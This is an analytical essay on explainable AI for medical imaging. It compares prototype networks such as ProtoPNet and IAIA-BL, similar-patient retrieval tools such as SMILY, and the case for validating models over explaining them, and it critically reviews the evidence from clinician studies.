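Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) developed ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* using photographs of 200 bird species, but the steps are the same for a scan. Convolutional layers turn the image into a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell, or patch, holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the image. ProtoPNet can compare parts of images because it keeps all 49 lists, whereas the Parkinson's network condensed its whole input into one.

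A prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype p and each patch z, the network computes the squared distance

d² = ‖z − p‖²

and converts it into a similarity,

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is high when the patch almost coincides with the prototype and falls towards zero as they move apart. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. The score for diagnosis c is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes,

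score(c) = Σⱼ w(c, j) · sⱼ

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a network of this type classifies breast masses with two prototypes per diagnosis. Let ε be 0.01, and let each prototype have a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant 1 (spiky edge) | 0.1 | 2.30 |
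| Malignant 2 (blurred edge) | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Benign 1 (sharp edge) | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| Benign 2 (smooth oval outline) | 4.0 | 0.22 |

The malignant score is 2.70 and the benign score 1.30, which gives an 80 per cent probability of cancer. A doctor can see that the diagnosis depends almost entirely on the spiky edge, and can check the scan to see whether the edge is spiky. If it isn't, the doctor can work out that without the first prototype the scores would be 0.40 and 1.30, and the diagnosis would change to benign.

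### How it learns the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its convolutional layers and its prototypes together, while the final weights stay at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. It minimises

Loss = CrossEntropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min_(j in class of i) min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min_(j not in class of i) min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

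where i runs over the n training images and z over the patches of image i. Cross-entropy penalises wrong or hesitant classifications. The clustering term, Clst, pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class, and the separation term, Sep, pushes the patches away from prototypes of the wrong classes. ProtoPNet therefore creates its clusters during training, whereas k-means has to make do with whatever groups the finished network happens to contain.

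The second stage is projection. The developer replaces each prototype with the closest patch from any training image of the same class:

pⱼ ← the patch z in that class with the smallest ‖z − pⱼ‖

From then on, every prototype is the latent representation of a real patch from a training image, not an average. To display it, the software draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the region of that image where the match is strongest.

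Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection changes each score by at most a fixed amount, which is small if the prototypes move little. A correctly classified image keeps its label if its top two scores were at least twice that amount apart before projection. The guarantee may therefore not cover patients near the boundary between two diagnoses.

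The third stage changes only the final weights. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning of the form "this is malignant because it doesn't look benign". The developer can repeat the cycle and remove prototypes that show background.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns. Several groups have since tested whether prototypes represent what they appear to. The layers that turn an image into patches are as hard to understand as those of any other deep network.

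### What changed for medical images

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms. They first tried the original design, which scored well on validation images but matched medically irrelevant regions. The maps of matching regions showed this, as Rudin would hope, although an ordinary heatmap might have done the same. The failure also means that a network can diagnose by comparing cases and still compare the wrong parts.

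To correct this, a radiologist on the team marked the edge of the mass in 30 images. Barnett and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises a prototype for matching anything outside the marked area, or for matching a mass of a different type. For the other training images, which had only a rectangle around the mass, the penalty applied outside the rectangle. They also averaged over the nine best-matching patches out of 196 instead of using only the best one, which made training less sensitive to the exact position of the best match.

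The network first classifies the edge of a mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with radiating spikes), terms that radiologists use in their own reports. A second layer then converts the three edge scores into a probability of cancer. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 per cent chance of being cancer, so a verdict of "benign" or "malignant" alone gives them little to act on.

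The final version has 11 prototypes. It identified the edge type correctly in 83 per cent of 78 test images (95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 92 per cent). Barnett and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with a black-box network, but with so few images they could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points.

The network also has no category for more than half of the 1,136 masses in the original dataset. The team left out 579 masses with obscured edges, because such edges usually lead to more imaging and are a poor guide to cancer. They also left out 41 masses with a rarer type of edge. Someone would have to screen out masses like these before using the network, because it would otherwise put each into one of its three categories.

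Barnett and colleagues say that a radiologist can check whether the network's output is plausible and overrule it when necessary. The claim for cluster centres is similar. Reader studies have since tested clinicians with related networks that estimate gestational age or classify EEG recordings.

One finding may fill much of a chest X-ray and another only a tiny spot, so XProtoNet lets the area of comparison vary. According to *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), it produces an occurrence map, which estimates where a finding appears, and combines the similarities over that area instead of relying on the best patch. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that XProtoNet beat the leading models on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). However, a comparison with other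 groups' models does not isolate the effect of the prototypes.

PIP-Net differs more from the original ProtoPNet. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain that PIP-Net's classes share prototypes, whereas each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class. PIP-Net also treats the feature map as a stack of maps, each showing where one prototype occurs, instead of comparing it with a stored list of numbers. The image parts that a doctor sees therefore illustrate a pattern the network detects, much as an exemplar illustrates a cluster.

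### Letting the clinician correct the match

A doctor who can see a bad match may want to correct it. In an earlier system, the doctor directs the model to the right region of an X-ray by drawing a box and naming the finding inside it. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) extends this system. Because a mistaken box could make the model worse, GRAPE calculates the average similarity between the box's contents and the prototypes for each finding before applying the correction. It issues a warning if another finding scores more than 0.05 higher than the one the doctor named.

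Khanbayov and colleagues tested the check by simulation, giving wrong labels to some of the 207 boxes drawn around tuberculosis findings. It caught 85.1 per cent of the mislabelled boxes and wrongly flagged 16.4 per cent of the correct ones, at a setting they had chosen using the same images. A stricter setting wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of the correct boxes but caught only 44.5 per cent of the mislabelled ones. On the NIH X-rays, which have 14 possible findings, the check caught 17.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent. Khanbayov and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study with clinicians.

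A more basic problem for auditing is that the warning appears whenever the doctor and the model disagree strongly enough, no matter which of them is right. A doctor who has correctly spotted the model's mistake would get a warning too. Given how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, some doctors would probably withdraw a correction they should have kept.

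*MEDFORMER-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) adds an optional prototype layer to MedFormer, a transformer-based classifier of medical images. The layer compares every image patch with every prototype and pools all the similarities instead of keeping only the highest. The paper describes no projection of prototypes onto real patches. A doctor could see which regions of the scan matched a prototype, but without projection the prototype need not correspond to any earlier case, so the doctor may have nothing to compare the scan with.

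### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Several of these papers report results for a similar network without prototypes. Macro-F1 in the table is the F1 score averaged over the possible diagnoses.

| Prototype network | Task | Measure | With prototypes | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, built on VGG-19 | Bird species | Accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet, built on ResNet-152 | Bird species | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% |
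| PIP-Net | Tuberculosis X-rays | Macro-F1 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| GRAPE, trained in stages | Tuberculosis X-rays | Macro-F1 | 0.866 | 0.993 |
| GRAPE, trained all at once | Tuberculosis X-rays | Macro-F1 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| MedFormer-UR | Breast ultrasound | Accuracy | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| MedFormer-UR | Breast tissue slides | Accuracy | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| MedFormer-UR | Brain MRI | Accuracy | 98.1% | 97.3% |
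| MedFormer-UR | Mammograms | Accuracy | 67.3% | 62.9% |

Chen and colleagues tried six base networks, and the two bird results are the extremes among them. ProtoPNet did better than the ordinary network with two of the six and worse with the other four. They reached 84.8 per cent accuracy by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, but a user would then have three sets of prototypes to look through.

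The MedFormer-UR figures look like the best evidence that prototypes cost nothing, but Sibhai and colleagues changed several things at once. Their model also estimates its own uncertainty and has an extra branch for refining image features, so the gains may have little to do with prototypes. (They also describe one collection of tissue slides in their section on data and report results for another.)

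The tuberculosis results, all from Khanbayov and colleagues' own runs, are less favourable to Rudin's argument. GRAPE scored 0.866 when most of the network stayed fixed during the last stage of training. It nearly matched the ordinary network when they trained everything together, but they attribute this to the underlying layers being free to change, not to better reasoning about findings.

GRAPE scored 0.866, up from 0.728 for its predecessor, and most of that gain seems to have come from replacing the weighted sum with a more complex final layer. With that layer, a doctor can no longer add up the evidence as in the breast example. Here GRAPE gained accuracy by giving up some transparency, which is the kind of trade-off Rudin doubts. This result comes from only one dataset, though, and on the NIH X-rays the two systems performed about equally.

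### Gains and costs compared with cluster centres

The main advantage of a prototype network is that it uses the earlier case it shows the doctor to compute its prediction. It also shows which region of the scan matched which region of the earlier case, unlike a whole-scan exemplar. The network can display its best matches for the rival diagnosis too, which might have helped with the borderline Parkinson's patients.

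These advantages depend on a match that makes sense to the doctor. Across five runs on the tuberculosis X-rays, GRAPE's strongest match for a finding lay inside the radiologists' box in only 8 per cent of cases on average. Khanbayov and colleagues attribute the low scores to the coarse 7-by-7 grid, but a doctor who checked the highlighted spot would still usually be looking outside the lesion.

A hospital can add cluster centres to a network it already has, but a prototype network requires new training. Training IAIA-BL took 50 hours on one graphics processor, which is inexpensive, but the radiologists' annotations probably cost more. If the hospital later retrains the network on new scans, it has to project the prototypes again, and clinicians who had checked the old prototypes need to check the new ones.

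With GRAPE, a developer can add a new finding from a single labelled image. But on the NIH X-rays, adding a finding reduced the macro-F1 by up to 6.7 points and changed which finding matched most strongly in 19 to 46 per cent of the boxes for other findings. Adding a cluster centre carries a similar risk.

The number of prototypes matters because someone has to review them. The Parkinson's system had only five centres, and the 11 prototypes of IAIA-BL are still manageable. But ProtoPNet started with 10 for each of 200 bird species, and GRAPE has 100 for each finding, or 1,400 for the NIH X-rays. Reviewing those 1,400 at one minute each would take a radiologist more than 23 hours. Many might also be redundant. In a version of GRAPE that ties prototypes to written descriptions of the findings, the 100 prototypes for a finding were almost identical to one another. Sharing prototypes between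 diagnoses, as PIP-Net does, can reduce the number.

ProtoPNet's prototypes also represent parts of images, while doctors often diagnose from the whole. A neurologist reading a DaT scan compares the two bright shapes to check whether they are symmetrical. ProtoPNet takes the best match for each prototype wherever it occurs and adds up the results, so its final layer cannot directly compare the two sides. The earlier layers may capture some of the comparison, because each patch can contain information about its surroundings, but the doctor would see only a small rectangle. It would be hard to recognise from that rectangle a stage of disease like those that clinicians assigned to the Parkinson's exemplars.

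Some prototype methods use whole cases. An earlier network by Li and colleagues had prototypes for entire images, but it needed an additional network to draw them, and Chen and colleagues say the drawings were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs. Bektaş and Gönen imagine a survival model that compares a patient with one person who died early and another who lived somewhat longer, and predicts an intermediate risk. A hospital using ProtoPNet could also show doctors the full scan and medical record behind each patch. Doctors could then compare whole patients, but they might give weight to features that the network did not use.

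## The case for showing similar patients before or beside the verdict

A doctor puzzled by a scan may look for earlier patients with similar scans and known diagnoses. Some researchers want software to find these patients and leave the comparison to the doctor. They treat the earlier cases as evidence about the new patient, so they care less whether a network used those cases to reach its diagnosis. They would show several real patients similar to the new one instead of one typical case. Some would show them before the network's verdict, or leave out the verdict.

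The order matters because an explanation shown with a verdict usually supports it. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call the usual design "oracular", meaning that the doctor receives one authoritative recommendation, often with a persuasive explanation. Similar cases can also persuade. In *Cases Are King*, a user study of explanations by example, the similarity between the earlier case and the new one affected how convincing people found the explanation and how much they trusted it. A wrong diagnosis can come with a very similar case, which would make the error more convincing. If the doctor instead sees similar cases with different diagnoses, the display doesn't settle the question, so the doctor has to compare them.

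### How the search works

The software computes a latent representation, or embedding, of every scan in an archive and of the new scan. It then ranks the archived scans by how close their embeddings are to the new scan's and shows the closest few with their diagnoses.

Closeness can mean the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, or their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

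which compares the directions of the lists and ignores their lengths. The two measures can disagree. If the new scan is at (1, 1) and the archive holds scans at (3, 3) and (1, 0), the distances are 2.83 and 1, so the second scan is closer. But the cosine similarities are 1 and 0.71, so by that measure the first scan is the better match. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, used cosine similarity because it had agreed best with people's own ratings of similarity in an earlier study.

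The developer also has to choose which network computes the embeddings. If the diagnostic network does this, the search returns patients whom that network represents as similar, and it may repeat the network's mistakes. With a different network, the cases are closer to a second opinion, but they reveal little about why the diagnostic network reached its verdict.

The software can show the doctor the closest cases overall or the closest cases for each possible diagnosis. If the five closest cases overall all had cancer, the doctor has in effect received a verdict of cancer. Showing the closest cases for each diagnosis avoids this by making sure the doctor sees an alternative. But it can make a clear case look doubtful, because there is always a closest healthy patient, however far away. Displaying the distances would help if doctors knew how to interpret them.

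### Neighbours or cluster centres

Showing individual patients has its clearest advantage over showing cluster exemplars when a disease is rare. Suppose an archive of 1,000 lung scans includes eight patients with a rare condition. If a developer divides the archive into five clusters, the eight will probably fall into a much larger cluster labelled as a common disease, and no exemplar will show the rare one. A search for similar patients can still return any of the eight. One of the spinal X-rays that Cabitza and colleagues used showed a type of fracture that accounts for about 3 per cent of fractures, and the search found an earlier patient with the same type. Such a search only works if the network places patients with the same rare condition near one another, which it may not learn to do from eight examples.

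Cluster centres need far less annotation than the full training set that a search tool draws on. Experts could discuss all five Parkinson's exemplars in an afternoon, but nobody could write notes on 66,176 training inputs. A search tool therefore has to rely on the hospital's existing diagnoses and reports, some of which will be wrong. One mislabelled scan makes little difference to a cluster labelled by majority, but a search may show that scan next to the patient as the best match.

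However, a search tool is easier to update after the network is retrained. The hospital can run its archive through the new network and store the new embeddings, and each diagnosis stays attached to its scan. With clusters, clinicians may have to redo their annotations.

The tens of thousands of training inputs in the Parkinson's data came from only about 70 people, so the three closest inputs could easily be three combinations of images from one person. A doctor might mistake these for three independent precedents. A search tool for such data should show at most one match per patient.

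Cluster-centre exemplars are better for privacy than a search tool that can show any patient in the archive. With five exemplars, a hospital could ask five patients for permission and replace any who refused with someone else from the same cluster. A search tool needs access to the whole archive wherever doctors use it, so a company selling the tool to other hospitals must either send them the patients' images or run the search on its own computers. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients with rare diseases, who are the easiest to recognise and for whom the search is most useful.

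One exemplar is also quicker to look at than a page of matches, and some specialists prefer a summary. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* reports interviews with two neurologists at a memory clinic, who found group-level explanations particularly useful for talking to other experts. They wanted no more than three to five key facts at a time. They saw examples of individual patients mainly as an aid for conversations with their own patients, and worried that the examples could cause needless anxiety. Two interviews can't establish what neurologists in general prefer, but they suggest that showing more cases is not always better.

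### Pathologists steering a search

SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) is Google's search tool for tissue slides. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team designed its controls with three pathologists over several months. The pathologists wanted to see the most similar images from different diagnoses, to guard against missing a diagnosis. They also wanted to decide what counted as similar, because a search might match the inflammation in a slide when they cared about the glands.

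SMILY represents each image by an embedding of 128 numbers, produced by a network that was not trained specifically for medicine, and shows about 15 matches per page. Two of the three ways a pathologist can refine the search are to crop the image to the part that matters and search again, or to pick good examples from the results and have SMILY search around the average of their embeddings. This average is a kind of cluster centre, but the pathologist chooses its members for the case at hand.

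The third way is to move a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts appeared in 100 images. For each concept, a simple classifier then found the boundary in the latent space between images with the concept and images without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary, V, leads towards more of the concept. If the original image is at q, setting the slider to 0.5 moves the search to

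q′ = q + 0.5 · V

and SMILY returns the images closest to q′. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

The controls worked as intended. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the slider rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. The sliders also made mistakes that an expert could notice. At its maximum setting, the fused-gland slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that the network treated as similar.

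Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists to each assess six prostate images that other pathologists had disagreed about. Each participant used SMILY for three images and an ordinary search page that listed the most similar images for the other three.

| Measure (7-point scale) | SMILY | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
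| Willingness to use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools (p = 0.55), which Cai and colleagues describe as no loss of accuracy. That claim is too strong for 36 readings with each tool, because a real difference of 10 percentage points would change only three or four readings. They acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

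The experiment compared a better search tool with a plainer one, so it cannot show whether pathologists diagnose more accurately with similar cases than without them. It does show that doctors can trust a tool more and find it more useful without diagnosing measurably better. Steering also took time, with the median sequence of refinements lasting 139 seconds when pathologists picked examples and 91 seconds when they used the sliders. That may be acceptable for a disputed biopsy, but it is too long for every slide in a day's work.

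The more interesting result for auditing is that the pathologists used the controls in two ways that a single fixed exemplar doesn't allow. Some moved the fused-glands slider back and forth and watched how the retrieved patients' diagnoses changed, to judge where their own patient belonged between the two grades. Others used the tools to work out whether a poor result was the software's mistake or their own.

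Companies have taken an interest in similar searches for chest CT, where types of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, can be hard to tell apart. Researchers from contextflow contributed to Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues' *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2022), and researchers from Siemens to Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021). *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues, 2025) has a first author who works at Fujifilm. Commercial involvement makes independent trials more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. What a trial measures also matters. *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether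 a search finds suitable cases of obstructive lung disease, but a search could do that very well and still not help a doctor who would have made the same diagnosis without it.

### Similar cases in place of a verdict

Cabitza and colleagues tested showing similar cases without a verdict. They worry that doctors who are given answers will come to depend on them and lose skill, so they propose "frictional AI", software that deliberately leaves some of the thinking to the user. They call their version a "pro-hoc" explanation, from the Latin for "instead of that", because the cases replace the machine's advice.

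Ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents each examined 18 X-rays for vertebral fractures, which gave 288 decisions. The doctors first recorded their own diagnosis. The software then showed three similar X-rays with their true diagnoses: the two closest that agreed with the doctor's answer and the closest one that did not. The doctors then gave a final diagnosis.

Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), wrongly calls it significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers. Cabitza and colleagues report the totals, and the counts for each group can be calculated from their percentages.

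| Group | Decisions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 | 137 | 145 |
| Residents | 108 | 1 | 3 | 90 | 88 |
| All | 288 | 11 | 5 | 227 | 233 |

If changing an answer were as likely to make it wrong as to make it right, 16 changes would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 about one time in five. The specialists' split of 10 to 2 is stronger evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 25, but it comes from one of two subgroups. The decisions were also not independent. The same ten people read the same 18 X-rays, so one or two helpful matches could have produced most of the corrections.

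Cabitza and colleagues overstate how much the cases helped the specialists. They say the cases helped avoid one potential mistake in every six diagnoses, a figure they derived from a standardised effect size. At that rate, the specialists would have avoided 30 mistakes in their 180 decisions. The specialists corrected ten mistakes and made two new ones, a net gain of eight, or about one in every 22 decisions.

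The type of error matters too. The reported rates imply that the doctors caught one more fracture than before and raised five fewer false alarms. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious, because the patient may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan that corrects it.

The doctors also looked at every X-ray twice, and some people correct themselves on a second look even without help. The experiment had no comparison group that looked again without seeing any cases, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the cases.

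The design may also have reduced the effect. Two of the three cases always matched the doctor's first answer, right or wrong, so a doctor who had missed a fracture saw two patients without fractures and one with. The doctor could easily have taken this two-to-one ratio as support for the original diagnosis, although it was fixed in advance and carried no information about the patient. Showing one case for each diagnosis would have avoided the problem.

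Sometimes the search returned patients whose diagnosis differed from that of the patient being examined. For one X-ray with a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, the most similar cases were patients without fractures. In another, the patient had no fracture but the closest case did. The two clinicians on the team thought that such matches could mislead a doctor. They were more positive about two difficult X-rays for which the search found patients with the same fracture at the front upper corner of a vertebra. They thought a doctor who noticed the resemblance would know where to look.

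The doctors rated the cases useful in 62 per cent of decisions, and when their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. The residents found the cases more useful than the specialists did, although the residents as a group did slightly worse after seeing them. Cabitza and colleagues treat the extra confidence as a benefit, but confidence that rises much faster than accuracy could make a doctor less willing to ask for a second opinion.

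### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

The group's later paper, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), compares the doctor to a judge who hears both parties before deciding. In its experiment, 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 X-rays, chosen for their difficulty, first alone and then with two heatmaps from the software, one for "fracture" and one for "no fracture". The software made no recommendation.

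On complex cases, experienced doctors became more accurate (p = 0.045), and confidence also rose. Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because two opposing explanations were too much to take in. The gains in the earlier experiment also went to the specialists. Comparing evidence seems to require enough knowledge to recognise which differences matter, so the method may be less useful to less experienced doctors, who need the most help.

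The statistical result is fragile. Two levels of experience and two levels of difficulty make four groups, and if the help had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19 per cent of the time. The result is also weak evidence about showing similar patients, because the doctors saw heatmaps. A heatmap is odd evidence for "no fracture", since the absence of a fracture has no location. An X-ray of a healthy spine that looks much like the patient's is easier to understand, so the judicial format might work better with similar patients, but this experiment didn't test that.

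### Whether gains this small are enough

Cabitza and colleagues (2024) estimate that establishing an effect as small as the one they observed across all doctors would take about 6,000 decisions, or more than 330 doctors reading 18 X-rays each. They suggest 320 decisions would be enough for experts alone, but this estimate uses the same effect size as the claim about one mistake in six, so it is probably too low.

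Withholding the network's verdict to prevent over-reliance could also reduce accuracy by more than this small gain. In the earlier example, the network was 15 points more accurate than the doctor, so withholding its verdict could give up all 15 points. An aid that adds two points doesn't make up for that. Leaving out the verdict makes more sense when the network is no better than the doctor, or when a hospital cares more about preserving its doctors' skills than about accuracy today.

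Showing the cases first and the verdict afterwards could keep much of the benefit of both. The doctor would record a diagnosis, compare the patient with similar cases, and then learn what the network concluded. A doctor who had just seen three similar patients with benign masses would have a specific reason to question a verdict of cancer. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports new research suggesting that adding explanations to an AI recommendation can do harm in some situations. If the harm comes from the explanations' persuasiveness, showing cases before any recommendation might avoid it.

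But a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may also reject good advice, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment usually did. Similar cases could weaken or strengthen that commitment. The experiments with SMILY and with spinal X-rays can't settle this, because the doctors in them never received a verdict to accept or reject.

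## The case for relying on validation instead of explanations

Developers of exemplars, prototypes and similar-patient searches all assume that a doctor who sees the right cases can judge a diagnosis better. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that any current kind of explanation achieves this. They think current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make a network's decisions transparent or reduce bias, as supporters hope, when the decisions are about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere), and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

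### Why a good explanation can come with a wrong diagnosis

A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis is right, but an explanation only concerns how the network reached it. Exemplars are especially prone to this problem, because nearest-centre classification always displays a case with the same label as the diagnosis. If the system mistakes a patient with Parkinson's disease for a healthy person, the doctor sees a non-patient exemplar from the cluster whose centre is closest to the patient, which is the best support the system has for the wrong diagnosis.

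The doctor may then believe the network made the match for a medical reason it never used. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Rudin similarly criticises explanations added after training, but she proposes a different kind of network, while Ghassemi and colleagues propose more testing.

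Reading explanations also takes effort. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, reviewed ten experiments and surveys with clinicians. In one of them, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists. Some skipped the explanations because they caused delay or seemed redundant, and others misunderstood them or used them to confirm a judgement already made. Naiseh's team then gave 41 practitioners four kinds of explanation for chemotherapy advice, one of which justified the advice with similar cases. Practitioners found the similar cases easier to understand than most of the alternatives. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the advice but did not help them identify wrong advice. The cases were tables of data instead of scans, but the result suggests that an easily understood exemplar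 may not be a good safeguard.

Relying on validation requires less of the doctor than relying on explanations. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, but they use the tests because somebody has measured how often the results are wrong. *To explain or not to explain?* describes the same argument for AI, that clinicians care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

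### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

A network can learn a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies a diagnosis in the training data but is medically unrelated to it. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to users who don't already suspect them.

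The team planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One cue was a hospital's tag, which they added to every hand X-ray from a child in the pre-puberty group so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images into the cue's class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

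They then tried three types of explanation. The first was heatmaps. The second was concept scores, which estimate how much a class depends on a concept that the user has to name, such as "hospital tag". The third was a case-based explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on the network's error for a new image:

influence(new, i) = −∇ℓ(new)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i)

Here ℓ is the error on an image, ∇ℓ shows how that error responds to small changes in the network's weights, and H is the curvature of the total training error at the current weights. The formula estimates how the error on the new image would change if training image i counted for more in training. Adebayo and colleagues calculated this estimate on a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

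Heatmaps generally marked the tag when the X-ray contained one and the network relied on it. They were much worse at revealing the blur. They also tended to mark the tag when the network did not rely on it, so a doctor could have rejected a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that, on X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from the two kinds of network were too similar to alert a user, but their figures are less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak on the paper's scale. Even if the heatmaps differ, a user normally has only one network and no clean version to compare it with.

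The influential training images are more relevant to exemplars, and they could mislead. For an X-ray with the tag, a larger share of the top-ranked images came from the correct class for the network that relied on the tag than for the normal one. A developer who treated agreement among the displayed images as a good sign would have preferred the faulty network. The same could happen with clusters, because a tag shared by every scan in a class would help make a tidy cluster.

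The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
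|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people with both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. This slightly understates the value of heatmaps, since people who saw them rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one even without a warning. Case-based explanations, which showed people training images, did worst. Without a warning, people who saw these images were less willing than the control group to recommend the spurious model, but equally unwilling to recommend the normal one. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but these give no sign that the images helped anyone tell the two models apart.

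The result transfers only partly to exemplars. The participants judged a whole model instead of single predictions, and they were not clinicians looking at scans. Influence on the error also differs from closeness in the latent space. But a doctor would face the same difficulty with an exemplar that carried a hospital tag. Radiologists see tags on X-rays every day, so they would be unlikely to suspect that a tag was the reason for a diagnosis.

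*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same problem with a different measure. Its more hopeful results suggest that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. That would help developers who can analyse explanations systematically, but it doesn't show that a doctor would notice the difference by eye.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the argument on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with predictions from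 a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also received explanations of the predictions. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays, and one of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

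Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour and colleagues estimated that heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), or about a fifth of the accuracy lost. The upper end of the interval would be nearly two thirds, so a useful effect is still possible, but the result makes it very unlikely that heatmaps solve the problem.

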